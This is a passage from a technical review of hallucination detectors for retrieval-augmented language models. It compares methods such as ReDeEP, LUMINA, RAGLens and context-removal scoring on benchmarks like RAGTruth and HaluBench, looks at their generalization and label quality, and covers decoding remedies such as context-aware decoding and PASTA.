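1. takes the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights,
2. averages the final-layer vectors of those tokens, and
3. computes the cosine similarity between that average and the final-layer vector of the response token.

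The attention weights only select the tokens, and the score measures how closely the response token resembles them. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong text, or that it attended to the right text but the output doesn't reflect it.

The memory score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities that the logit lens gives just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The detector combines the scores as

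α · (sum of memory scores) − β · (sum of context scores)

and averages the result over the response. Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.6, and the detector uses one head and one layer. If "Thursday" has a context score of 0.8 and a memory score of 0.1, the result is 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.38. If "1889" has a context score of 0.3 and a memory score of 0.4, the result is 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, which is more suspicious. A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text. It finds the context chunk that a head attends to most and compares it with the response chunk using a separate embedding model.

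In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones, which seems to support the attention hypothesis. But Sun and colleagues also found that when the model hallucinated, the heads attended to the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model more often loses the information after attending to it than overlooks it. GPT-4o judged which passages were relevant after being shown the error and the reason for its label, so it may have classed passages as relevant too readily.

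### How much does the memory score add?

Sun and colleagues also tested each score alone. The AUROC on RAGTruth was:

| Model | Version | Context score only | Memory score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tokens | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chunks | 0.710 | 0.618 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 13B | Tokens | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chunks | 0.723 | 0.661 | 0.824 |
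| Llama 3 8B | Tokens | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chunks | 0.692 | 0.608 | 0.729 |

Adding the memory score to the context score raises AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 in the token version and by 0.04 to 0.10 in the chunk version.

These figures pool RAGTruth's three tasks, which have very different error rates. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tried a rule that labels every business overview as hallucinated and everything else as faithful. The rule ignores the response, yet its AUROC for Llama 2 7B was 0.712, close to ReDeEP's. Within single tasks, the token version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business overviews, which is worse than guessing. For the other two models, single-task scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. Much of ReDeEP's overall result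 on RAGTruth therefore seems to come from telling the tasks apart.

ReDeEP also needs different heads, layers and coefficients for each model and dataset. On RAGTruth, the token version uses 10 feed-forward layers in Llama 2 7B and 30 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers add too much information from memory. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the RAGTruth settings for Llama 3 8B to another dataset, Dolly, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

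### LUMINA: random documents and late predictions

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, a paper for ICLR 2026, wanted a detector that doesn't require choosing heads or layers. To measure use of the context, they run the model on the same answer twice, once with the real documents and once with documents from an unrelated question. They then compare the next-token probabilities P and Q at each position. Their distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, takes into account how similar the tokens are. With the similarity function they chose, it simplifies to

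½ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

where μ_P and μ_Q are the average token embeddings under P and Q, after scaling each embedding to length 1. If the real documents move all the probability from one token to another, the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens. For two tokens with a similarity of 0.1, that is 0.9. For "Tuesday" and "Thursday", whose embeddings are probably much closer, it might be only 0.2. The measure therefore gives little weight to some of the differences that matter most for faithfulness.

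To measure use of memory, Yeh and colleagues look at how late in the network the final prediction appears. They use the logit lens to find the probability p_l that each layer l gives to the token that ends up most likely, and compare it with that token's final probability p_L:

Σ l · (1 − min(p_l / p_L, 1)), over all layers l before the last

Suppose a four-layer model ends with a probability of 0.8 for "Thursday". If the first three layers give it 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the sum is 0.5. If they give it 0, 0 and 0.4, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5. The method divides this sum by a term that depends on each layer's uncertainty, then subtracts the context score, giving the two equal weight.

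The assumption that a late prediction means reliance on memory is doubtful, because many of the heads that bring in the context's answer are in the middle and late layers. An answer copied faithfully from the context can therefore also appear late. Yeh and colleagues tested their two measures more directly than Sun and colleagues tested theirs. In all four models they tested, the context score was higher with documents and the memory score was higher without them. The tests covered more than 65,000 tokens and compared averages, so they show that the scores tend to move in the right direction, but not that a high memory score for a particular word means the word came from memory.

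The table compares LUMINA with ReDeEP and length-normalized entropy, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. HalluRAG is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All figures are AUROC.

| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
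| Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 13 points on HalluRAG, which matches LUMINA's lead over the best competing method on Llama 2 13B. Its lead over ReDeEP is larger, at 15 to 24 points. But the paper's precision and recall figures imply that the HalluRAG test had only 79 answers per model, of which 10 to 20 were hallucinated. On Llama 2 7B, plain entropy did almost as well as LUMINA.

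On RAGTruth, LUMINA leads ReDeEP by at most 5 points, and on Llama 3 8B LUMINA is slightly behind. The mix of tasks could inflate these results too, since LUMINA's memory score and the error rate are both higher for business overviews than for summaries. Yeh and colleagues found that many of the errors LUMINA missed were in summaries, where most of the text is faithful and keeps the average score low. They recommend evaluating each task separately.

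### Learning the signal from labelled errors

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) present RAGLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize. Without defining context use or memory use in advance, RAGLens records each feature's highest value in a response, keeps the features that best predict the labels, and trains a classifier that adds up their separate effects.

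One useful feature in Llama 3.1 8B activates on unsupported dates and numbers, such as an August release date when the context gives none. On RAGTruth, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841 for Llama 2 7B and 0.896 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP. RAGLens has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from many labelled responses, while ReDeEP uses labels only to choose its settings. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) also reports that trained detectors beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth, by 6.5 to 10.3 points. Neither result shows that a detector's accuracy comes from separating memory from context.

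### Scoring a sentence with and without its context

A more direct way to test dependence is to remove the context. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) keeps the answer fixed and has a language model, the scorer, compute the answer's probability under different contexts. The scorer need not be the model that wrote the answer, so the method also works for models whose internals are private. Bouke uses these deletions to decide whether a statement has a source in the context, while ContextCite uses similar ones to find that source.

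Suppose the context is the two-sentence article about the Eiffel Tower, and the answer contains "It reopens on Thursday". With invented natural-log probabilities:

| Token | Full article | No article | Without the closure sentence | Without the reopening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| reopens | −0.5 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| on | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Thursday | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
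| Average | −0.3 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The gap is the average with the full article minus the average without it, here −0.3 − (−1.8) = 1.5. This is the logarithm of the ratio that Shi and colleagues computed, averaged over the sentence. Removing the closure sentence lowers the average by 0.2 and removing the reopening sentence lowers it by 1.0, so the method returns the reopening sentence as the likely source. If "It was completed in 1889" averages −0.6 with the article and −0.7 without, its gap is only 0.1, so the detector flags it.

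Computing the gap takes two runs of the scorer and no training. Bouke's fuller version divides the context into five chunks, which takes seven runs. It then trains a small classifier on the scores and the sentence's length and perplexity. On single sentences from RAGTruth, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745 across six scorers, and the classifier had 0.773 with the largest scorer. Perplexity alone had 0.597 to 0.666. The classifier also worked within each task, with 0.80 on questions, 0.78 on summaries and 0.74 on business overviews, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain its result.

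Scoring by sentence matters. When Bouke gave every sentence the gap of its whole answer, the AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.690.

### Comparison with models that check the text

MiniCheck and AlignScore are separate models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. Bouke compared the scores with both models and with a 14-billion-parameter language model that judges each sentence. Compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per sentence.

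| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5B scorer | 0.717 | – | – | 429 |
| Gap, 14B scorer | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 | – |
| Classifier, 14B scorer | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 17,897 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 | – |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 | – |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 717 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 20,376 |

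According to the abstract, the method needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's compute. That is true of the gap with the smallest scorer, which has an AUROC of 0.717, but the version that reaches 0.773 needs almost as much compute as the judge. MiniCheck is more accurate than either version and needs less than twice the compute of the smallest-scorer version. The best argument for the gap is that it needs no labelled data or specialized model. Adding Bouke's scores to the weaker checkers improved them by 0.03 to 0.07, but it didn't improve the judge, or MiniCheck when it had the full context.

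All the methods did worst on the short answers, which come from the RAGBench dataset. Bouke attributes this to memory, since a scorer that has memorized the answer gives it almost the same probability without the passage. That is probably part of the reason, but MiniCheck's AUROC also fell, from 0.831 to 0.647, even though it doesn't compare probabilities with and without the passage. Bouke also had to truncate the text in 23% of these cases, and the dataset may be harder or have less reliable labels.

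### Comparing internal vectors

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compare a model's internal vectors with and without the documents instead of its output probabilities. For each token i of the answer, they compute the change

Δh_i = h_i(with documents) − h_i(without documents)

They also compute a second vector that allows for support that reaches a token through earlier parts of the answer:

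c_i = Δh_i − Σ a_ij Δh_j, over earlier answer tokens j

where a_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j. A classifier trained on labelled tokens uses both vectors. A final smoothing step makes neighbouring tokens more likely to get the same verdict, because human annotators mark whole phrases.

On the RAGTruth questions, the detector's AUROC for single tokens was 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for a version of RAGLens that Furumai and colleagues adapted to tokens. For whole answers, neither detector was consistently better. Comparing the two runs explains little of the token-level lead. With Qwen3-8B, a classifier that used only Δh scored 0.907, about the same as the 0.908 for RAGLens, which runs the model only with the documents. Adding the indirect-support vector raised the classifier's score to 0.916, and smoothing raised it to 0.937.

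### What dependence misses

A sentence can be faithful without depending on the context, and can depend on it without being faithful. More invented scores for Bouke's method show how this happens:

| Sentence | Faithful? | Gap | Largest drop from removing one chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It reopens on Thursday", stated once in the context | Yes | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "It reopens on Thursday", stated in two chunks | Yes | 1.5 | 0.2 |
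| "It is in Paris", stated in the context | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "It was completed in 1889", not in the context | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "It reopens on Tuesday", a misreading | No | 0.55 | 0.2 |

Like other leave-one-out tests, removing one chunk at a time misses support that two chunks share. The gap is measured with the whole context removed, and LUMINA replaces all the documents, so neither has this problem.

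Neither method can easily detect support for a fact the model has also memorized. The scorer gives "Paris" a high probability with or without the article, so the sentence gets the same scores as the unsupported one about 1889. ReDeEP's context score could still be high, because it depends on resemblance to the text the heads attended to. Its memory score might rise too, if a feed-forward layer makes "Paris" more likely. Sun and colleagues did find lower memory scores in faithful responses to questions the model could answer without the context than in hallucinated responses. But they didn't compare those faithful responses with faithful responses to questions the model couldn't answer without the context, so how memorizing the answer affects the score remains unclear.

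The misreading has a higher gap than the true sentence about Paris. The article makes "Tuesday" less likely but "reopens" much more likely, so the average hides the error. If the scorer misread the article in the same way, "Tuesday" would also become more likely, and the sentence would look fully supported. ReDeEP and LUMINA have a similar weakness because both rely on vectors in which "Tuesday" probably resembles "Thursday". The article can also make an unsupported remark on its topic more likely, such as "Many tourists were disappointed".

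Bouke's classifier detected contradictions about as well as additions (AUROC 0.777 and 0.770). It may have helped that none of the scorers had written the answers, because a different model is less likely to repeat the answering model's misreading.

Another solution is to use dependence only to find the relevant text, and then check whether that text supports the claim. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each part of a response back through the model's layers to the parts of the context and the earlier response that contributed most to it. They then check the part against those sources with a version of AlignScore that they trained further on labelled responses. They report better overall results than earlier detectors on RAGTruth and Dolly. The checker would receive "It reopens on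 Tuesday" together with the sentence that gives the day as Thursday.

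## Do attention-based detectors work on new data, and what do they add?

Most of the detectors described so far score well on text similar to the examples used to set them up. In practice, people will run them on other documents, often with answers from another model. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, tested five attention-based detectors on answers from six sources and measured what attention adds to other signals from inside a model. Two detectors did about as well on new sources as on familiar ones, while a simplified Lookback Lens did no better than chance on new sources. Adding attention to the other signals sometimes improved detection, but less often than the paper's headline result suggests.

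### Six sources of answers

The test uses HaluBench, a collection of answers with their contexts. It draws on RAGTruth, CovidQA and PubMedQA (both medical), FinanceBench (company filings), DROP (many questions need counting or arithmetic) and HaluEval. Qwen3-8B reads the context, the question and an existing answer, and the detectors use the model's attention.

Each detector except RAUQ uses about 150 labelled answers to choose a single setting, such as a layer or a set of heads. Volodichev and colleagues chose the setting on one source and tested it on all six, then repeated this for each source. The average AUROCs were:

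| Detector | Setting chosen with labels | Same source | Other five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | Number of copying heads | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LLM-Check | Layer | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | Heads | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens, at most ten heads | Heads | 0.66 | 0.51 |

RAUQ has no setting to choose, so choosing settings on other sources could not lower its score. INTRYGUE's average score fell by about 0.01, but its scores differed widely between sources. With its setting chosen on the other five sources, it scored 0.92 on HaluEval, 0.89 on RAGTruth, 0.55 on PubMedQA and 0.41 on DROP. A score below 0.5 means that it tended to rate faithful answers as more suspicious than unfaithful ones. INTRYGUE rates answers as less suspicious when the model seems to copy them from the context. The right answer to an arithmetic question often doesn't appear in the context,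 which may explain the reversal on DROP.

No detector scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench, whichever source it was set up on. Each source has only 138 to 166 test answers, and the typical margin of error is ±0.09, so a score of 0.53 is indistinguishable from chance. Some of the same researchers also developed INTRYGUE and TOHA, although TOHA did poorly.

### The Lookback Lens and other trained detectors

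This test uses a much simpler version of the Lookback Lens, which averages the lookback ratios of at most ten heads instead of weighting all 1,024 with trained positive and negative coefficients, as Chuang and colleagues did. The drop to 0.51 therefore shows that a small set of heads chosen on one source doesn't work on the others, but not that the full classifier would fail in the same way.

Some of the reversals are large. The simple version scored 0.31 on RAGTruth when its heads were chosen on CovidQA. Choosing the heads on all six sources together didn't help, and the average score was 0.48. Evidently, the same change in a head's attention can accompany faithful answers in one dataset and unfaithful answers in another.

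In Chuang and colleagues' own tests, the full classifier stayed above 0.80 on marked phrases from a new task but scored only 0.66 on eight-token windows. Matys and colleagues also got 0.51 when they tested the published classifiers, which is better evidence against the full version than the ten-head result.

Classifiers trained on hidden states also do poorly on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one on RAGTruth, using Llama 2 7B. Its AUROC was 0.80 on RAGTruth, a figure inflated by that dataset's mix of tasks, and fell to 0.51 on SQuAD, which is about chance.

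*TriLens* (2026) reports better transfer for a classifier that uses the entropy of the logit-lens predictions at each layer. When trained on one of four benchmarks and tested on another, it scored 0.85 on average and above 0.79 in every case. These scores may overstate how well the method would do elsewhere, because one of the four benchmarks is HaluEval, whose labels are partly predictable from the wording of the answers.

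### What attention adds to other signals

A model that reads an answer also produces hidden states and next-token probabilities, at no extra cost. Attention statistics are worth collecting only if they improve on those. To test this, Volodichev and colleagues trained logistic regressions on four kinds of input:

- seven attention statistics from copying heads, such as the highest weight and the entropy,
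- 64 numbers that summarize the attention-sink scores of every head,
- 64 numbers that summarize the hidden states of one middle layer, and
- nine statistics of the next-token probabilities.

They used Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets: the RAGTruth questions, HaluBench, and TRIVIA+, a newer set of answers based on retrieved text. This makes 12 pairs of dataset and model. The main measure was

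F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful, and the recall R is the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags.

The paper's headline figure, a significant improvement in 6 of the 12 pairs, counts a pair if any one of four additions helped. That makes 48 comparisons, of which 8 were significant gains:

| Addition | Significant gains | Size of those gains in F1 |
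|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics, added to probabilities | All 4 models on RAGTruth | 0.074 to 0.126 |
| Seven statistics, added to hidden states | 2 models on RAGTruth | 0.043 and 0.080 |
| Seven statistics, added to both | None | – |
| Sink scores, added to hidden states | 2 models on HaluBench | 0.035 and 0.050 |

The seven statistics therefore gave no clear benefit to a detector that already had both hidden states and probabilities. Some of the gains in F1 may also depend on the detector's threshold. Adding the seven statistics to the hidden states of the smallest model raised F1 on RAGTruth from 0.557 to 0.637, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose only from 0.864 to 0.871.

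The gains from sink scores on HaluBench are more convincing because AUROC rose there too, by about 0.03. Sink scores measure how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens anywhere in the text, so this result is not direct evidence about attention to the context.

On the HaluBench test answers, the seven attention statistics by themselves had F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.64, barely better than flagging every answer as unfaithful. Since 409 of the 904 answers are unfaithful, flagging all of them gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.45, for an F1 of 0.62.

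### Comparison with judges and checkers

Bouke found that models trained to compare a claim with a text beat scores based on removing the context. In Volodichev and colleagues' tests, the comparison was closer. These are the AUROCs with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as reader, next to the best of nine language models acting as judges and MiniCheck, a specialized checker:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
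|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attention statistics | 0.838 | 0.652 | 0.666 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.793 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Sink scores | 0.872 | 0.871 | 0.801 |
| Hidden states | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states and sink scores | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.751 |
| Best judge, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |

The combination of hidden states and sink scores beat the judge on two datasets, using a model less than half the judge's size. Either input alone gives most of that accuracy, which suggests that the two contain much of the same information. In all 12 pairs, the combination also beat the same Qwen3 model prompted to act as a judge.

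However, the trained detectors had the advantage of training on 2,263 to 4,206 labelled answers from the same dataset as the test. The judges' prompts contained at most eight examples, and labels from the dataset were used only to choose the prompt and set the threshold. Volodichev and colleagues didn't test the combined detectors on a different dataset from the training one. Trained classifiers often fail on unfamiliar data, so a judge or a checker is probably the safer choice for someone with no labels from their own documents.

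### What a second model's attention can show

In these experiments, the detector uses attention from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. A small open model can therefore check text from a large private one, as with Bouke's scorer.

When a small model reads a private model's finished answer together with the article, the small model's attention reflects how the answer relates to the article, not how the private model produced it. Suppose the article says the Eiffel Tower will reopen on Thursday, but the private model writes "Tuesday". The small model's copying heads may find no match for "Tuesday" in the article, and a detector can use that as a warning. But the private model's own heads may have given "Thursday" plenty of weight before it wrote "Tuesday".

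A detector of this kind can therefore work well even if neglecting the context never causes errors. Its accuracy is not evidence of whether the model that wrote the summary or answer gave the context too little attention.

### The cost of extracting attention

Storing every attention weight in a single layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte of memory for a text of 4,000 tokens, and four times as much if the text doubles in length. FlashAttention avoids storing them all by working through the text in blocks and keeping only running totals.

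Some statistics can be computed in the same procedure. In the "lift failed so" example, the exponentials of the scores were 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. A program can keep one total for all the tokens, 11.11, and another for the tokens from the article, 10.11. Dividing the second by the first gives the attention mass on the article, 0.91, without storing any weights, and computing the lookback ratio takes little more than this.

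Sink scores take more computation. Each one adds up the attention weights that a token receives from many later positions. The program can calculate a position's weights only after completing that position's total, so it has to compute the attention scores a second time. TOHA still needs the full table of weights.

Computing the statistics for five detectors with Volodichev and colleagues' program added 16% to the running time of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it added about 170% at 2,000 tokens, although the whole run still took less than a tenth of a second. These percentages don't include running the reader itself, which takes extra time when another model wrote the answer. The program works only on finished answers, so it can't yet warn of an error while a model is writing.

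### Position and repetition

The reversal that Zohrabi and colleagues found in image descriptions, where invented objects got less attention on average but more at most positions, is an example of Simpson's paradox. Position explains the lower average, but the higher attention at a given position turns out to be largely an artefact as well. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and real objects get more repeat mentions. With made-up numbers for a single position:

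| | Attention at first mention | Attention at repeat mention | Share of first mentions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.30 | 0.20 | 90% | 0.29 |

Real and invented objects get identical attention in both situations, but invented ones get more on average. When Zohrabi and colleagues separated first mentions from repeats, most of the difference disappeared.

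Their detector, HaloProbe, deals with this by training two models. One estimates the probability g that an object is real from surface features such as position and repetition alone. The other estimates a probability f from attention and other internal signals as well, using data rebalanced so that the surface features no longer predict the label. HaloProbe combines them as

fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

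If f is 0.4, the result is 0.86 at a point in the description where 90% of objects are real, and 0.4 where half are. Surface features still affect the result, but they can't be counted as evidence from attention. HaloProbe also uses each head's attention separately, because attention averaged over heads added little information after controlling for position and repetition.

No comparable test is reported for the text detectors described here, although the same mistake could occur with summaries. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized articles of 5,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.73 in the first part to 0.60 in the last. The model's attention to its own summary was also nearly four times as high at the last sentence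 as at the first or middle one.

Mistral 7B showed neither pattern consistently. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that attention to earlier output contributes to the errors. That may be right, but comparing two models is weak support. A better test would compare supported and unsupported sentences at the same position in the summary. Otherwise, a detector could beat chance on the Llama summaries just by picking up how late each sentence comes.

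Researchers can check whether a detector's score correlates with answer length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, using questions without a supplied text. On one dataset, it reports correlations of −0.13 to −0.16, which shrink to between −0.02 and −0.04 after controlling for whether the answer is correct. On another dataset, a correlation of up to −0.18 remains after the same adjustment. The same calculation would be easy to run on lookback ratios.

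### Clues in the answers themselves

A detector can also do well because of how the dataset was built. In HaluEval, most faithful answers are short names and most unfaithful ones are long sentences. Volodichev and colleagues found that the number of words in an answer separates the two with an AUROC of 0.97. HaluEval supplies 10,000 of the 14,900 answers in HaluBench. On all of HaluBench, a classifier given the words of the answer but not the context or question scored 0.84.

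They therefore kept only the 1,108 HaluEval answers they could match for length, and used the filtered collection in all the tests described above. Length then scored exactly 0.5 on HaluEval, while INTRYGUE still reached 0.92, so length can't explain that result. Other clues remained after the filtering, since the words of the answer alone still scored 0.66 on the whole filtered collection, about the same as the seven attention statistics. On the RAGTruth questions, the attention statistics did clearly better, scoring 0.84 to 0.86 compared with 0.73 for the words.

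Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found the same weakness in HaluEval when they compared 22 detectors, mostly based on hidden states or output probabilities. A simple measure of word overlap scored 0.98. Their own detector scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. They consider HaluBench much cleaner and report scores of up to 0.91 on it, but in their results table word overlap alone scores 0.77 there.

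Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that every method is close to chance on RAGTruth, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table again includes values outside that range, 0.78 for one method and 0.39 for another. Volodichev and colleagues got about 0.86 on the RAGTruth questions using hidden states and far more training examples. The conclusion that nothing works on RAGTruth is therefore too strong, though the gap between the two studies shows how much results can depend on the setup.

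### Labels made by models

Many of these tests use a language model to label which answers are wrong. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people checked GPT-4o-mini's labels on 200 answers. The model caught 96% of the errors, but the raters accepted 26% of the answers it had labeled wrong. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so GPT-4o-mini's usual error rate is probably lower.

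Random mistakes in the labels make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose that 26% of the answers labelled unfaithful are really faithful, and that all the other labels are right. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of

0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.80

because it can only guess between two faithful answers. Systematic mistakes can have the opposite effect. If the judge tends to reject long answers, a detector that responds to length will look better than it is.

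The choice of labels can matter more than the choice of detector. *The Illusion of Progress* compares GPT-4o-mini's labels with labels based on word overlap with a reference answer. One detector it tests is perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. For Mistral 7B's answers to one set of questions without a supplied text, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with the overlap labels and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Most differences between attention-based detectors are far smaller than this gap of 0.27.

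### From AUROC to false alarms

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the number of false alarms does. Nearly half of the HaluBench test answers are unfaithful. In RAGTruth, by contrast, only 4.9% of GPT-4's answers to questions had a marked error. If a detector catches a share r of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the faithful ones, and a share π of all answers are unfaithful, the share of its warnings that are correct is

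rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Finding f from an AUROC takes an assumption about the scores. The table assumes that the scores of faithful and unfaithful answers follow bell curves of equal width, and sets each detector to catch 80% of the errors. It gives the false alarms per 1,000 answers and the share of warnings that are correct:

| AUROC | False alarms if 45% are unfaithful | Correct warnings | False alarms if 5% are unfaithful | Correct warnings |
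|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 331 | 52% | 572 | 7% |
| 0.88 | 113 | 76% | 196 | 17% |
| 0.92 | 69 | 84% | 120 | 25% |

The Lookback Lens scored an AUROC of 0.66 on windows from a new task, while hidden states and sink scores reached about 0.88 at best on HaluBench. If 5% of answers were unfaithful, even the better detector would be wrong in five out of six warnings.

Raising the threshold has a limited benefit. At a threshold that flags only 5% of the faithful answers, the detector with an AUROC of 0.88 catches about 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 answers and still raises 48 false alarms.

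## Does making a model attend more to the context make it more faithful?

To test whether low attention to the evidence causes unfaithful text, researchers would need to raise the attention weights on the evidence, change nothing else, and see whether the errors disappear. Few experiments come close. Some well-known remedies for "insufficient attention" don't change the attention weights, and the remedies that do usually change something else as well.

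### Amplifying the effect of the context

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues proposed along with the hypothesis, works on output probabilities. At each step the model runs once with the document and once without it. The new probability of a token y is proportional to

p(y | with document) × [p(y | with document) / p(y | without document)]^α

The ratio measures the document's effect, and α sets how strongly to amplify it. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logits, so in terms of logits the formula becomes

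new logit = (1 + α) × (logit with document) − α × (logit without document)

Here is the question about Argentina's World Cups with made-up logits and α = 1:

| Token | With document | Without document | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Two | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

"Two" was ahead by 0.5 and is now behind by 1.5. If these were the only possible tokens, the probability of "Three" would rise from 0.38 to 0.82. Any α above 0.25 would change the answer.

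With α = 1, LLaMA-30B's exact-match score on NQ-Swap rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With α = 0.5, an automatic score for the factual consistency of CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose from 76.8 to 87.8. Some of the gain on summaries may have come from less random sampling. The baseline sampled its tokens at random, and the adjustment gives even more probability to the most likely tokens when the document makes the model more confident.

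These are 2023 results for a model without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap, and its score on the unaltered Natural Questions passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having been trained on that dataset.

Both runs use the model's ordinary attention weights, and the method only amplifies effects the document already has. If a token's logit is 2.0 in both runs, it stays 2.0 for any α. So when the method corrects an answer, the document must already have been moving the model towards the right token, but not far enough. Low attention weights could explain why the effect was too weak, but so could a large contribution from memory or heads that suppress copying.

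### Choosing among samples

Chuang and colleagues use the Lookback Lens to guide decoding. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat generates eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores each candidate from its lookback ratios, and the highest-scoring one is added to the text. The detector has to score several tokens at a time because all possible next tokens share the same attention weights.

The researchers ran the same search with other classifiers. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives the percentage of correct outputs:

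| How the next piece is chosen | XSum summaries | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token, no candidates | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Classifier on hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Vectara's entailment model | 59.0 | 74.2 |

The classifier trained on the same labels but using hidden states did not improve the summaries, so the lookback ratios helped find better candidates. An entailment model that reads only the text did equally well, but it was trained on about 700 times as much data. In conversations, a GPT-4o score for faithfulness rose from 6.08 to 6.27 out of 10, while general quality stayed at 5.10.

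Guided decoding changes which generated text is kept without changing how the model attends, so it would work just as well if a high lookback ratio were only a symptom of faithful text. GPT-4o both labeled the detector's training data and judged the output, so the detector may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences.

### Highlighting a passage

PASTA, the method in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), edits attention weights. A user marks part of the prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If a head gives the marked text 0.05 of its attention, the unmarked text's share falls from 0.95 to 0.0095 before rescaling, and the marked text ends up with 0.05 / 0.0595, or 0.84.

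To choose the heads, the researchers steer each one by itself on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keep those that rank highly on every task. For LLaMA-7B, 50 to 100 heads worked best.

One test uses prompts stating that a person previously had one profession but currently has another, followed by a question. The user marks the new fact. A case counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one:

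| LLaMA-7B | Successes |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.5% |
| New fact between asterisks | 57.7% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 87.5% |
| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 98.8% |
| PASTA, heads chosen partly on this task | 99.6% |

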